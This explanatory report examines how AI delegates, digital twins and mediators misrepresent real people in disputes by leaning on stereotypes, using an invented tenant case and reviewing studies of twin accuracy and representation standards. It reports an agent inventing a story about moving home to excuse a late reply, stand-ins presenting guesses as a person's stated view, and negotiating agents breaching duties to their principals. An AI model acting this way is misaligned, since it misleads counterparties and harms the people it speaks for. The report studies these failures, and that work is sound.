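# Harms when a stereotyped AI stand-in represents a real person in disputes

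## What an AI stand-in is and how it enters a dispute

An AI stand-in is an AI system whose output other people treat as the position of a particular real person, called the represented person. Such systems have begun to haggle over second-hand goods for their owners and to answer employees in a chief executive's name. The represented person may never have seen the output. When the system has little information about them, it may rely on what it associates with people of the same age, sex, religion, class or nationality, and the other side then treats a stereotype as that person's position.

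Whether an AI counts as a stand-in depends on how listeners use its output, regardless of the technology behind it. A chatbot that helps a tenant word a complaint is not a stand-in, since the tenant reads the draft and sends it herself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the distinction. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from one language model in three different arrangements. The Advisor proposed a move and the player decided. The Coach waited for the player's own proposal and criticised it. The Delegate played the turn for the player, so only the Delegate counts as a stand-in. Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), yet the groups' joint gains rose significantly only with the Delegate, because players with the other two kept changing or ignoring suggestions that would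 have helped.

The chip traders lost money by interfering with their agents, but people in a dispute may still need to interfere. The experimenters had assigned each player a value for every colour of chip, so what a player wanted was never in doubt. What a neighbour wants is often less clear, and interfering is how a tenant would catch a false account of her own view.

Stereotypes can enter a dispute when an AI system supplies the content of what is said as well as delivering it. Delivery by machine alone does not raise the problem. Jerome Dewald, a 74-year-old representing himself before a New York appeals court, played a video in which an invented man presented Dewald's own legal arguments. Dewald had had trouble speaking fluently at earlier hearings. According to MDZ's *Un abogado usó un avatar de IA en una defensa*, the judge had the screen switched off and objected that nobody had told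 her what it was.

### Delegates, digital twins and mediators

An AI delegate takes an absent person's place in a discussion, vote or negotiation, whether that person sent it or someone else did on their behalf. Economists use a similar term. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital settings for "human principals", the people it represents. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small working example, a week-long market that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran among 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. The agents then haggled on the office chat system without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods,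 and one received a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned.

A digital twin is a model built from data about one person to answer as that person would. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital-currency company Circle, trained one on his podcast interviews, his public writing and internal communications. He first used it to help with drafts. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that he then let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it because he could not meet them all himself.

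The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer replica of a physical system. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, point out that the comparison misleads when the twin stands in for a colleague, because the people who consult it already have a relationship with that person. If a colleague doubts the twin's answer, the twin's picture of the person may be incomplete, the colleague may not know what the person thinks on the matter, or the language model may have made something up. The colleague can't tell which from the outside. Andersson and Elmqvist reached this conclusion by reasoning about a system they were still designing, without an experiment. The point hardly needs one, because the obvious check is to ask the person, whose absence was the reason for using the twin.

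An AI mediator helps parties reach agreement. Any mediator needs some idea of what each party would accept, and an AI mediator may predict it. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), which writes statements meant to win a whole group's agreement. According to the summary in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), participants in a large British study rated it above human mediators. As long as the parties read each proposal and answer for themselves, a wrong prediction leads to another round of redrafting. The mediator becomes a stand-in when its prediction replaces a party's answer, for instance when it drops a proposal without asking a party because it expects that party to refuse.

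These forms differ in who sends the system and who can correct it. A delegate at least nominally belongs to the person it speaks for. Anyone with enough data can build a twin, and a mediator works for all the parties or for whoever hired it. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, distinguishes delegates from twins mainly by whether the person can correct them. People usually get no further say over how a twin portrays them, while a delegate can report back for revision, as delegates do on Habermolt, the public discussion platform Low and Duys built. The forms can also be combined, as when a delegate consults a twin of its owner before it votes or a mediator runs a twin of each party.

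### What counts as a dispute

In this report, a dispute is any situation in which people's interests conflict and something will be settled between them, including bargaining, complaints, mediation, court proceedings and group decisions. Allaire's twin is not in a dispute when it explains company strategy to a new employee, but it would be if she asked it whether Allaire would back her in a quarrel with her manager and then acted on the reply.

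The test scenarios in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) give a fair idea of the range of bargaining and complaints an agent might handle. They cover 18 kinds of negotiation. In 13, the agent faces an institution, such as a refund desk, an insurer, a hospital's billing office or a landlord. In the other five, it faces another private person's agent, such as a roommate's or a subletter's. Liu takes the agent's duties from American agency law. The agent must act for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority the principal gave it, keep confidences, make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf, and pursue available remedies. Across 17 openly available models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one of the duties Liu scored. That figure excludes false claims to the other side, because Liu drew up a procedure for judging them but left it out of the reported numbers. Each agent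 also receives a written mandate that includes the worst terms the principal would accept, so the tests measure how well an agent follows wishes it has been given, which is easier than guessing them.

In court proceedings, the person represented may be dead and impossible to consult. At a sentencing hearing in Arizona in May 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey played a video in which an AI likeness of him spoke of forgiveness to Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot and killed him in a road-rage encounter. The judge imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter; the prosecution had asked for nine. In 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing. According to KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026), the appeals judges wrote that the video erased the line between what the family thought Pelkey would have said and what he might actually have said. They found that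 it had played some part in the length of the sentence, even though the likeness had introduced itself at the start as an AI recreation. Prosecutors, who are appealing to the state's Supreme Court, had defended the video as an accurate portrayal of Pelkey's character. The words came from what the court called his sister's imaginings, not from an AI system's guess at his views, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*. The case shows how readily a court can treat a reconstruction as the person himself, even when a human wrote the words.

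Group decisions are the least formal kind of dispute and probably the most common. Low and Duys begin with a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while one of the people affected is absent.

### Nadia and the music room

This report uses a similar invented case throughout. Nadia is 67 and religiously observant. The tenants of her building are arguing over a proposed music room that would stay open late at night. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), Nadia's position is 8. An AI delegate takes part in the discussion in her place. It has never asked her about music, noise or the building, and its file on her contains little beyond her age and religion. It estimates her position at 3 and argues for a ban in her name.

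The 3 is what statisticians would call a prior. A group-based prior is what a system assumes about a person from group membership before it takes account of anything they said. A simple way to picture its role is as a weighted average:

estimate = w × (what the person has said) + (1 − w) × (what the system expects of the group)

Here w runs from 0 to 1 and grows as the system learns more about the person. Language models do not actually compute this sum, but it shows why it matters when a system knows little about someone. With w at 0, the estimate for Nadia is the group figure, 3. If one conversation had revealed her own figure, 8, and raised w to 0.5, the estimate would have been 5.5, on the other side of the midpoint.

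An AI stand-in normally has little information about the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later market in which employees traded books, agents that had chatted with their people for five minutes ranked pairs of books the way the person did 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate with each other, treats faithfulness to the user as a central question of trust for such "personal delegates".

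### Caricatures, mistakes and lies

Estimating a stranger's view from their group can be reasonable. Perhaps most observant people of Nadia's age prefer quiet at night, and 3 is a fair guess. But a 3 means only mild opposition, so it doesn't justify the speech for a ban.

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) studies what language models write when asked to answer as a member of a group. It uses a definition of caricature from Perkins (1975), in which a caricature exaggerates its subject's features in a way that distinguishes the subject from others. A complete distortion is therefore not a caricature, and neither is an answer that is merely influenced by group membership, since groups do differ on some topics. In one example, GPT-4 kept to the topic when asked to write about computers and electronics as "a person", but turned to issues of identity when asked to write about it as a nonbinary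 person.

The measurement follows the definition in two steps. The first checks whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into kinds, can tell the group member's answers from those of an unspecified person on the same topic. If it cannot, there is no caricature. Otherwise, the second step scores the answers from 0, where they read like an unspecified person discussing the topic, to 1, where they read like the model writing in the group's voice with no topic at all. A speech about soundproofing and closing times would score near 0 whichever side it took, while a speech about prayer and early nights would score near 1 even if it ended by supporting the music room.

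A newspaper cartoonist exaggerates a politician's own features, but a system given only a person's group exaggerates group traits that the person may not have. Caricature here therefore means a portrayal that exaggerates the traits associated with a person's group and leaves out what is particular to them. A stereotype is the generalisation about the group that a caricature exaggerates in portraying one person. Misrepresentation, in the everyday sense rather than that of contract law, is a mismatch between what a stand-in puts forward as a person's position and what the person holds. A stand-in can caricature someone without misrepresenting their position. If Nadia had in fact wanted a ban, a speech about prayer and early nights would have got her position right and still caricatured her.

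An ordinary mistake is one that the person's group did not cause. In Project Deal, during an exchange about a day out with an employee's dog, one agent excused its late reply with a made-up story about moving into a new home. Anthropic calls such details confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human being online. The story had nothing to do with anyone's age or religion. A practical test for telling ordinary mistakes from stereotyped ones is to change the group and keep the rest of the file the same. Nadia's age and religion did not cause the error if a secular tenant of 27 would also have come out at 3, but they very likely did if that tenant would have come out at 7.

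A deliberate lie requires asserting something one believes is false in order to deceive. Nadia's delegate did not lie about the music room in that sense, since 3 was its estimate. The case would change if the file had contained her 8 and whoever ran the delegate had told it to argue for a ban anyway. It is harder to excuse the delegate for saying "Nadia wants a ban", which presented a guess as a report. Low and Duys want agents to learn the difference between having a real basis to speak for someone and guessing, and Andersson and Elmqvist want the listener to see whether an answer relays something the person wrote or reconstructs it. If the delegate had admitted that it had never discussed the matter with her, its number would have been just as wrong, but the neighbours would have known it was a guess.

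### The questions her case raises

What happened to Nadia raises several questions, which may have different answers. Was she misdescribed, and if so, does the fault lie in the five-point gap between 3 and 8, in the reasons the delegate gave, or in both? Did she lose by it? She did if the proposal fails by one vote, but if it passes by thirty she gets her music room anyway. Was she insulted? A wrong to a person's standing as someone owed respect is a dignitary harm, and she can suffer one even if she loses nothing else. Did she lose her voice, meaning the chance to state her own case in her own terms to those who decide? Did she agree to any of this, either beforehand or through ratification, which is a person's later approval of what someone said or did in their name? What view is now recorded as hers in the minutes, and could she get it changed? Who answers for the speech, given that she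 did not write it and the delegate cannot be held to account as a neighbour could? Would silence have been better? That depends on the default, meaning what happens in a dispute if nobody speaks for the person. Nadia would have been better off without her delegate if the committee counts absent tenants as having no objection, but if it counts them as opposed, she would have been on the wrong side either way.

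## How group information shapes what a stand-in says

Nadia's delegate started from her age and religion and produced a speech supporting a ban. Most stand-ins run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. That training text rarely covers the person being represented, so information about them usually comes from the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults by putting material about each person into the prompt and instructing the model to imitate them. The material ranged from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview.

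### From a name to a speech

A prompt can reveal a person's group without stating it. If Nadia's file had left out her religion, the system might have guessed it from her surname or how she signs her emails. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which models trained to express neutral views still linked names and dialects with stereotypes, and in which chatbots adjusted their answers to the identity they attributed to a user. The paper gives the example of a travel agent program that books a flight with two stops instead of a direct one because it assumes the user won't pay more. The program never mentions this assumption, so the user doesn't know to correct it.

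Correcting the system may not be enough either. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) gave models artificial conversations that contained stereotypical cues about the user. The models inferred the user's group from the cues, and for some groups the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity.

Once the system has placed a person in a group, it has to fill in whatever the person never told it, which is usually most of what matters. The two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues collected covered childhood, work, health, money, religion and politics. For 200 of the participants, the researchers had a model read the transcript and judge whether it contained the person's answers to 150 survey questions. The transcript stated the answer for 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For questions about social and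 moral attitudes, those figures were 1% and 24%. The model's judgements are approximate, but they suggest that even after a long interview, a system would have to guess most of a person's moral views.

Some of the guesses follow closely from what the person said. One participant said they had been on disability for about 17 years, so the model could conclude that they had no supervisor at work. Another described themselves as very liberal on almost everything, and the model used that to infer their view of the death penalty. The second inference depends on what liberals usually think. A person's own words can therefore lead the model to rely on a group-based prior, which will be wrong for liberals who support the death penalty.

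The system then has to turn its guess into an answer. Suppose it estimates that 60% of tenants like Nadia oppose late music. If it always picks the more likely side, it will represent all of them as opponents, including the 40% who are not. In a debate it also has to give reasons. It has none from Nadia, so it draws them from the same associations that produced the guess, which is why a speech about a music room ends up mentioning prayer and early nights. Because the system is instructed to speak as Nadia, it gives the speech in the first person and doesn't mention that her position was inferred from a 60% estimate.

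### Weighing a person's words against the group

Suppose Nadia does say something about the music room. How far should her remarks move the estimate away from what the system expects of people like her? The weighted average introduced earlier gives her own words a weight of w and the group average a weight of 1 − w. For a simple case, statistics has a standard formula for w:

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

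Here n is the number of statements. The variance within the group, τ², measures how widely its members' views spread around the group average. The noise in one statement, σ², measures how far it tends to stray from what the person really thinks. Statements stray because people exaggerate, joke and answer slightly different questions from the one in dispute. The group average deserves more weight, and the person's statements less, when members of the group think nearly alike (small τ²) or when the statements are vague or off the subject (large σ²).

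This example uses τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, and assumes that Nadia's remarks average 8, her true position. One remark gives w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and an estimate of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0, so the delegate would still argue against the room. Three remarks raise the estimate to 5.1, just past the midpoint. Sixteen remarks give w = 16/20 = 0.8 and an estimate of 7.0.

This illustration doesn't describe how a language model computes, but it shows two ways a guess can go wrong. The system can be mistaken about the group's average or about how much the group's members differ. The numbers above probably contain the second mistake. With τ² = 1, about two thirds of the group would fall between 2 and 4, and on a bell curve only about one member in 3.5 million would be at 8 or above. Nadia's presence in the building therefore makes it more likely that her group is much more varied than the system assumes. If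 the group's views have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (τ² = 6.25), a single remark from her should get a w of 0.61, which moves the estimate to just over 6.

### The Columbia mega-study

Experiments can test whether real systems give people's own statements enough weight. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered studies for *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, mostly designed by researchers at Columbia University. They measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or to apply for a particular job. The 1,784 participants had earlier answered over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers put all of each person's answers into a model's prompt to make a digital twin, then asked the person and the twin the same new questions.

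To score accuracy, the researchers divided the average distance between the twin's answers and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. It is easy to score high on this measure, so they compared the twins with cruder substitutes.

| Basis of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
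|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions, including the 14 facts | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model was only 0.002 more accurate with hundreds of answers than with demographic facts alone, which could easily be chance. The correlation, which measures whether the twins differ from one another in the way the people do, rose more clearly, to 0.197, but that is still low.

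The correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics alone, the model might predict 3 for both, which is one point off each time. With the full data it might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but ranks the two people correctly. Something close to this happened in the experiment, where the correlation for that question rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

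In a dispute, the two measures serve different purposes. A twin that puts Nadia at 4 and another observant tenant at 3 may be right about which of them is keener on the music room. That would help a landlord decide whom to approach first, but a delegate that relied on the 4 would still vote against Nadia.

The study also compared the full twins' answers with three other sets of answers. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, the full twins were on average 0.132 away from the twins built from demographics alone, 0.175 from the model with no personal information and 0.252 from their own humans. Part of the distance to the humans is unavoidable, since people's answers vary from day to day and one model's outputs resemble each other. The gap between 0.132 and 0.175 is harder to explain this way, because the same model produced all the answers involved. Peng and colleagues conclude that the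 twins relied heavily on demographic characteristics despite all the other information they had.

They describe the model's generic answer as a prior, like the group average in Nadia's case, and find that the twins' answers stay too close to it. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some errors came from the model's general outlook and had little to do with anyone's group. Twins were more likely than their humans to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. In a dispute with a landlord, a tenant's twin might therefore express more trust in the landlord than the tenant would, whatever her age or religion.

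The twins represented some people worse than others. They were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for those with strong political views. They were also less accurate for people who attended religious services very often or very rarely than for those who attended moderately, so a twin of someone as observant as Nadia would probably be less accurate. Correlations were higher on questions about conflict and personality than on questions about politics or those where one answer would make a person look good.

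Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with several other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation in any version was 0.232, from the GPT-4.1 model they had started with. A conventional statistical program, trained on up to 650 participants' actual answers to each new question, also stayed below 0.29, so the language models were not the only cause. The 500 answers apparently contained little of what determines how a person responds to something new.

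### Why interviews gave better results

The best-known evidence that personal information does help comes from Park and colleagues. Their first analysis, which used OpenAI's older GPT-4o, produced a widely quoted figure of 85% for twins built from interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, compares this with about 70% for twins given only a person's demographics and treats the 15-point difference as the best available estimate of how much an interview adds to a demographic stereotype.

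The 85% is relative to how consistently each person answers. People do not answer the same survey identically twice, so the researchers repeated their questions after two weeks. They then divided the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. A twin can therefore score 100% without getting every answer right, as long as it matches the person's answers as often as the person does when retaking the survey.

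Relative scores can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. In the current version of the study, Park and colleagues reran the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, using 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%, which is already about 75% of participants' own consistency. Adding demographic facts raised the match only to 60.4%, and a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 59.7%. Interviews reached 69.4%. Interviews combined with survey answers reached 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from the demographic score to participants' own consistency.

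These results look much better than Columbia's, but the two studies are hard to compare. Peng and colleagues object that outsiders can't get the interviews from the original version of Park's study, so they can't judge how much the transcripts revealed about the test questions. They also object that Park's group computed correlations across questions for each person, while the Columbia group computed them across people for each question. This makes a large difference because nearly everyone approves of some things and disapproves of others. A twin can use that general pattern to give answers that rise and fall with Nadia's across many questions, even if it has no information about her. But the pattern doesn't help predict which of a hundred tenants want the music room.

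The current version answers part of this. Park and colleagues compared every interview question with every survey question and dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had largely asked already. Keeping them would have raised the interview score by three points. The gain over guessing the most common answer also can't come from general knowledge, since the most common answer already reflects it. Academic researchers can now apply for access to the survey answers, but the interviews remain closed, so nobody outside the project can rebuild the twins. Three of the authors founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds shares in it. They state that the data collection and first analyses came before the company.

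Park and colleagues also ran Columbia's tests of stereotyping. Twins built from demographics failed in the way Peng and colleagues had described, matching the model's generic answer 75% of the time and the actual person's answer 61% of the time. Twins with interview and survey data matched the person more often (73%) than the generic answer (64%). The researchers also compared each twin with the person and with a prediction from demographics alone. Twins built from the short self-written paragraph were closer to the demographic prediction by 15.6 percentage points, while the twins with the most data were closer to the person by 3.6 points.

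So simulating people with language models does not inevitably produce stereotyping. The interviews cannot be the whole explanation, because survey answers alone scored 69.3%, practically the same. Whether the information bears on the question seems to matter more. In the attitude survey it often did, since a person's views on one social issue help predict their views on another. When the same participants played economic games for real money, the transcripts gave a basis for predicting their moves in only 5.5% of cases, and the most detailed twins did no better than the demographic ones. Most of the Columbia questions were similarly far from the material used to build the twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which first built those twins, had reported a relative accuracy of about 88% on questions closer to that material.

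A delegate could thus know a great deal about Nadia's life and still not know what she thinks when the tenants turn to soundproofing. In the formula, remarks about her childhood are very noisy evidence about a music room. A few questions on the disputed matter would probably help more than a long general interview, and general interviews can be shorter than two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

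Fairness between groups improved less evenly than accuracy. In the current results, the accuracy gap between racial groups was 1.8 points wider with interviews than with demographics alone. Park told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that interviews lead models to make race-based generalisations less often because they capture people's idiosyncrasies, and that may still be true. Adding the survey data narrowed the gaps between groups defined by education, income and political outlook, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

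Other recent work suggests that a low average error is little reason to assume a stand-in has captured an individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many came close on average by staying near the typical score, so they predicted poorly for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only on some traits. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a separate test, Psych-201, in which telling an ordinary chat model to adopt a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals.

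### People who differ from their group

A stand-in that leans on group information does little harm to people who are typical of their group. Nadia, however, combines traits that a model treats as unlikely to occur together. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, called this an incongruous persona, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. They gave models both traits and asked them to write as that person. The models followed these instructions less reliably than instructions for a congruous persona, and sometimes produced the demographic group's typical stance instead of the assigned one. The models are now old, but the result is troubling because the prompt included the person's view. If Nadia's delegate had the same weakness, it could have argued for a ban even if it had been given her 8.

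Models also tend to make groups look more uniform than they are, which Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call flattening. Peng and colleagues cite their work for the finding that generated answers are too similar. Flattening harms people whose views are unusual for their group in two ways. The system's first guess is far from their view, and because it treats the group as nearly unanimous, it gives too little weight to anything they say to the contrary.

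Alexander and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, often made the same everyday decisions for every member of a group. For each race, gender identity or political outlook, the model invented 20 characters with different names, backgrounds and preferences. It then chose between two reasonable actions for each character in scenarios drawn from a survey of how Americans spend their time. The researchers collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly, and in 48.6% of them all 20 members of at least one group chose the same action. Every non-binary character made their own name tag when they could have taken a printed one. Only a quarter of the very conservative characters filled in the census online, compared with all the characters in every other political group. Agents on Habermolt also produced similar opinions when they formed them on their own.

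The 48.6% does not estimate how often agents stereotype people, because Alexander and colleagues were looking for differences and replaced scenarios that showed none. They also told the model which group each character belonged to, whereas a real agent might have to infer it. The patterns do not seem peculiar to one model, however. When the researchers reran 306 of the scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order in more than 90% of cases.

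Choices like these can affect a dispute before anyone starts arguing. Native American and Pacific Islander characters used formal channels such as apps and forms in 39.9% of the relevant cases, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent with this tendency might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving its owner with less evidence for a later complaint.

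Group information doesn't always push a model towards the stereotype. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), 748 people worked on a survival problem in groups of four and elected a leader. When names and genders were visible, the groups chose men 64% of the time, although men made up half the members and did no better at the task. The researchers then had small models, current in April 2025, vote as each participant, using that person's demographic details and the group's discussion. Gemini and GPT reproduced the preference for men. Claude tended to choose the most capable candidate, so it agreed less often with the people it was imitating.

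Claude's votes were arguably better, but a delegate is supposed to vote as its owner would. A model that corrects for prejudice can misrepresent a person just as much as a model that shares the prejudice. The direction of the error may depend on which company's model the delegate runs on.

Listeners can't be relied on to notice either kind of error. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of their scenarios and asked which scenario in each pair more urgently needed a review for bias. Some participants objected to stereotypes, but others accepted them as realistic. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that this made women look scared of everyone, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Only a minority of participants gave reasons the researchers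 could analyse, so the study cannot show how common it is to accept stereotypes as realistic. But neighbours who hear that an observant woman of 67 opposes a late-night music room have little reason to ask whether she ever said so.

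## What counts as misrepresenting a party

A stand-in can be wrong about someone and still count as their representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Andrew Rehfeld's theory holds that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. By that test, Nadia's delegate represented her as soon as the committee treated its speech as hers. Whether it also misrepresented her depends on how that speech compares with her views, and the two can differ in at least six ways. The table illustrates these with further invented details.

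| What a stand-in can get wrong | Nadia | Her delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 out of 10 in favour | 3 out of 10 |
| Reasons | She taught the piano and has no space for one at home | Prayer and early nights |
| Priorities | The room matters more to her than a new lift | The lift comes first, because she is 67 |
| Strength of feeling | She would happily wait a year for the room | The matter is urgent |
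| Concessions | She would accept closing at ten, but not an hourly fee | Nothing short of a ban will do |
| Manner | Blunt, with jokes | Solemn |

### Getting some of it right

A stand-in can get a person's position right and their reasons wrong, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested how much each matters to people. They used a questionnaire to work out which option each of 121 participants' values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Participants then compared three chatbots. One recommended the favoured option and argued from the participant's values. Another recommended the same option but argued from a competing value, and the third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite option.

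In 40% of choices about which chatbot to ask for advice, participants picked the one that shared their values but disagreed with their decision. In 29%, they picked the one that agreed with their decision for different reasons. This preference disappeared when they considered letting a chatbot act for them. All three chatbots were then about equally popular, so even matching both the decision and the reasons gave no clear advantage, and in 38% of cases participants wanted none of them. The study doesn't show how people would react to a delegate that had actually misquoted them, because the tasks were hypothetical and participants didn't see how the chatbots would handle them.

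Errors about priorities are easiest to measure when people have to divide a fixed sum. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI representatives split a budget between four priorities. The researchers compared two budgets by adding up the differences, halving the total and subtracting the result from 100. Suppose Nadia would give 50% of the building's funds to the music room, 20% to the lift, 20% to the garden and 10% to lighting, while her delegate proposes 20%, 50%, 10% and 20%. The differences add up to 80, so the similarity is 60 out of 100. The delegate could score this badly even if it knew that she supported the music room, because it would still have to guess what she would give up for it.

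Anthis and colleagues also found that an agent's manner and its readiness to compromise can affect the result. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the final budget when they were told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Telling them to rely on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. Language models played the represented people as well as the agents, so the effects may differ in size in real disputes. Still, a delegate that got Nadia's 8 right but assumed that a woman of 67 would be brief and accommodating could easily win less for her than she would have won herself. When the researchers ran the process with 746 real people, one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

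A single instruction can produce several of these errors at once. The prompt that Qian and colleagues used to simulate voters gave the model a demographic profile and told it to keep all its reasoning, language and judgements consistent with that profile. A stand-in that followed this instruction and had no other information about Nadia would have to take her position, reasons and tone from her group. It might also make her views too consistent with one another. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), conservative views were more strongly associated with opposition to regulation among digital twins than among the people they copied.

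### Judging a stand-in by the outcome

Some of these errors may not matter much. Nadia might not care that her delegate left out her jokes if she got her music room. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. By their standard, a stand-in represents someone well if the group's decision turns out as well for the participants as it would have if that person had taken part.

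They first consider requiring an exact copy, a stand-in that would say the same things as the person, with the same probabilities, in every situation. They argue that this asks too much, because some differences in wording have no effect on the decision. They also think it is incomplete as a way of scoring imperfect copies, since a small difference in one remark can grow as others respond to it. Their alternative compares what the decision is worth to people. In simplified form:

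gap = the largest difference, across the procedures considered, between the expected payoff with the person and the expected payoff with the stand-in

A payoff is the value of the final decision to a participant, and "expected" means averaged over the ways the discussion might go. A gap of 0 means perfect representation. Taking the largest difference stops a stand-in from passing because it happened to do well under one procedure. Low and colleagues summarise the standard as reaching the same collective outcome as the person would have. The formal version is slightly looser because it also accepts a different outcome of equal value. For example, if none of the tenants cares about the colour of the music room's walls, a stand-in that leads the group to choose a different colour still passes.

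To test whether language models could meet this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records from the research behind the Habermas Machine. Groups of three to five people in the UK had written opinions on political questions, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. An AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person wrote a critique of the draft, and the mediator revised it. In the test, stand-ins wrote only the critiques. Each stand-in's prompt contained the person's opinion on the question and their opinions and critiques on other questions.

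The researchers trained a small and a larger model to reproduce the critiques of 1,828 people, then tested them on 462 others who had discussed different questions. In the main test, they replaced real critiques with generated ones and had the mediator revise the statement again. Another model estimated how much the people whose critiques were replaced would agree with the new version. Estimated agreement fell significantly with untrained stand-ins. With trained ones, it fell little or not at all, whether the researchers replaced one person's critique or the whole group's.

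A stand-in can leave out a person's reservations. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well, without mentioning this worry. The larger one also agreed but included the warning about people leaving.

These stand-ins had a large advantage over Nadia's delegate because they started from the person's stated opinion on the question under discussion. The person's other writings also helped. Versions given demographic details instead were much worse at predicting what people had actually written, and adding demographics to the writings made almost no difference. The test's main weakness is that nobody asked the participants whether they accepted the new statements. If the model that estimated their agreement shared a stand-in's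 mistaken assumptions about them, the test would miss the error. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be firmer evidence, and they intend their stand-ins for simulations, not for replacing people in real decisions.

### Three cases

Suppose Nadia's delegate votes for the music room because it assumes that a religious woman of 67 would like somewhere to sing hymns. In a secret ballot, she gets the same result as if she had voted herself, so the delegate meets the outcome standard. In an open discussion, the committee might respond by buying hymn books instead of a piano. The delegate would then fail the standard, because Nadia would get less out of the room. But the standard misses the case where the room is exactly as she wanted and the only lasting effect is that her neighbours believe something false about her. She may find that insulting, and in the everyday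 sense the delegate has certainly misrepresented her reasons.

Defenders of the standard can reply that the neighbours' beliefs are part of the outcome and should count towards Nadia's payoff. That works, but it makes the standard stricter. Jarrett and colleagues' standard lets a stand-in differ from the person only in ways that don't affect anyone's payoff. If Nadia's payoff depends on every impression the delegate creates, few such differences remain, and the standard comes close to requiring the exact copy it was meant to replace.

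Stereotyped reasons are also a practical problem, because a dispute rarely involves only one question. A delegate that requests the room for hymns has no basis for deciding whether Nadia would accept a ban on drums. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports that digital twins predicted people's ratings more accurately when their explanations resembled the people's own, although a language model judged the resemblance. In principle, a test that included the later questions would catch a stand-in whose reasons lead it to wrong answers, but nobody can test every question that might come up.

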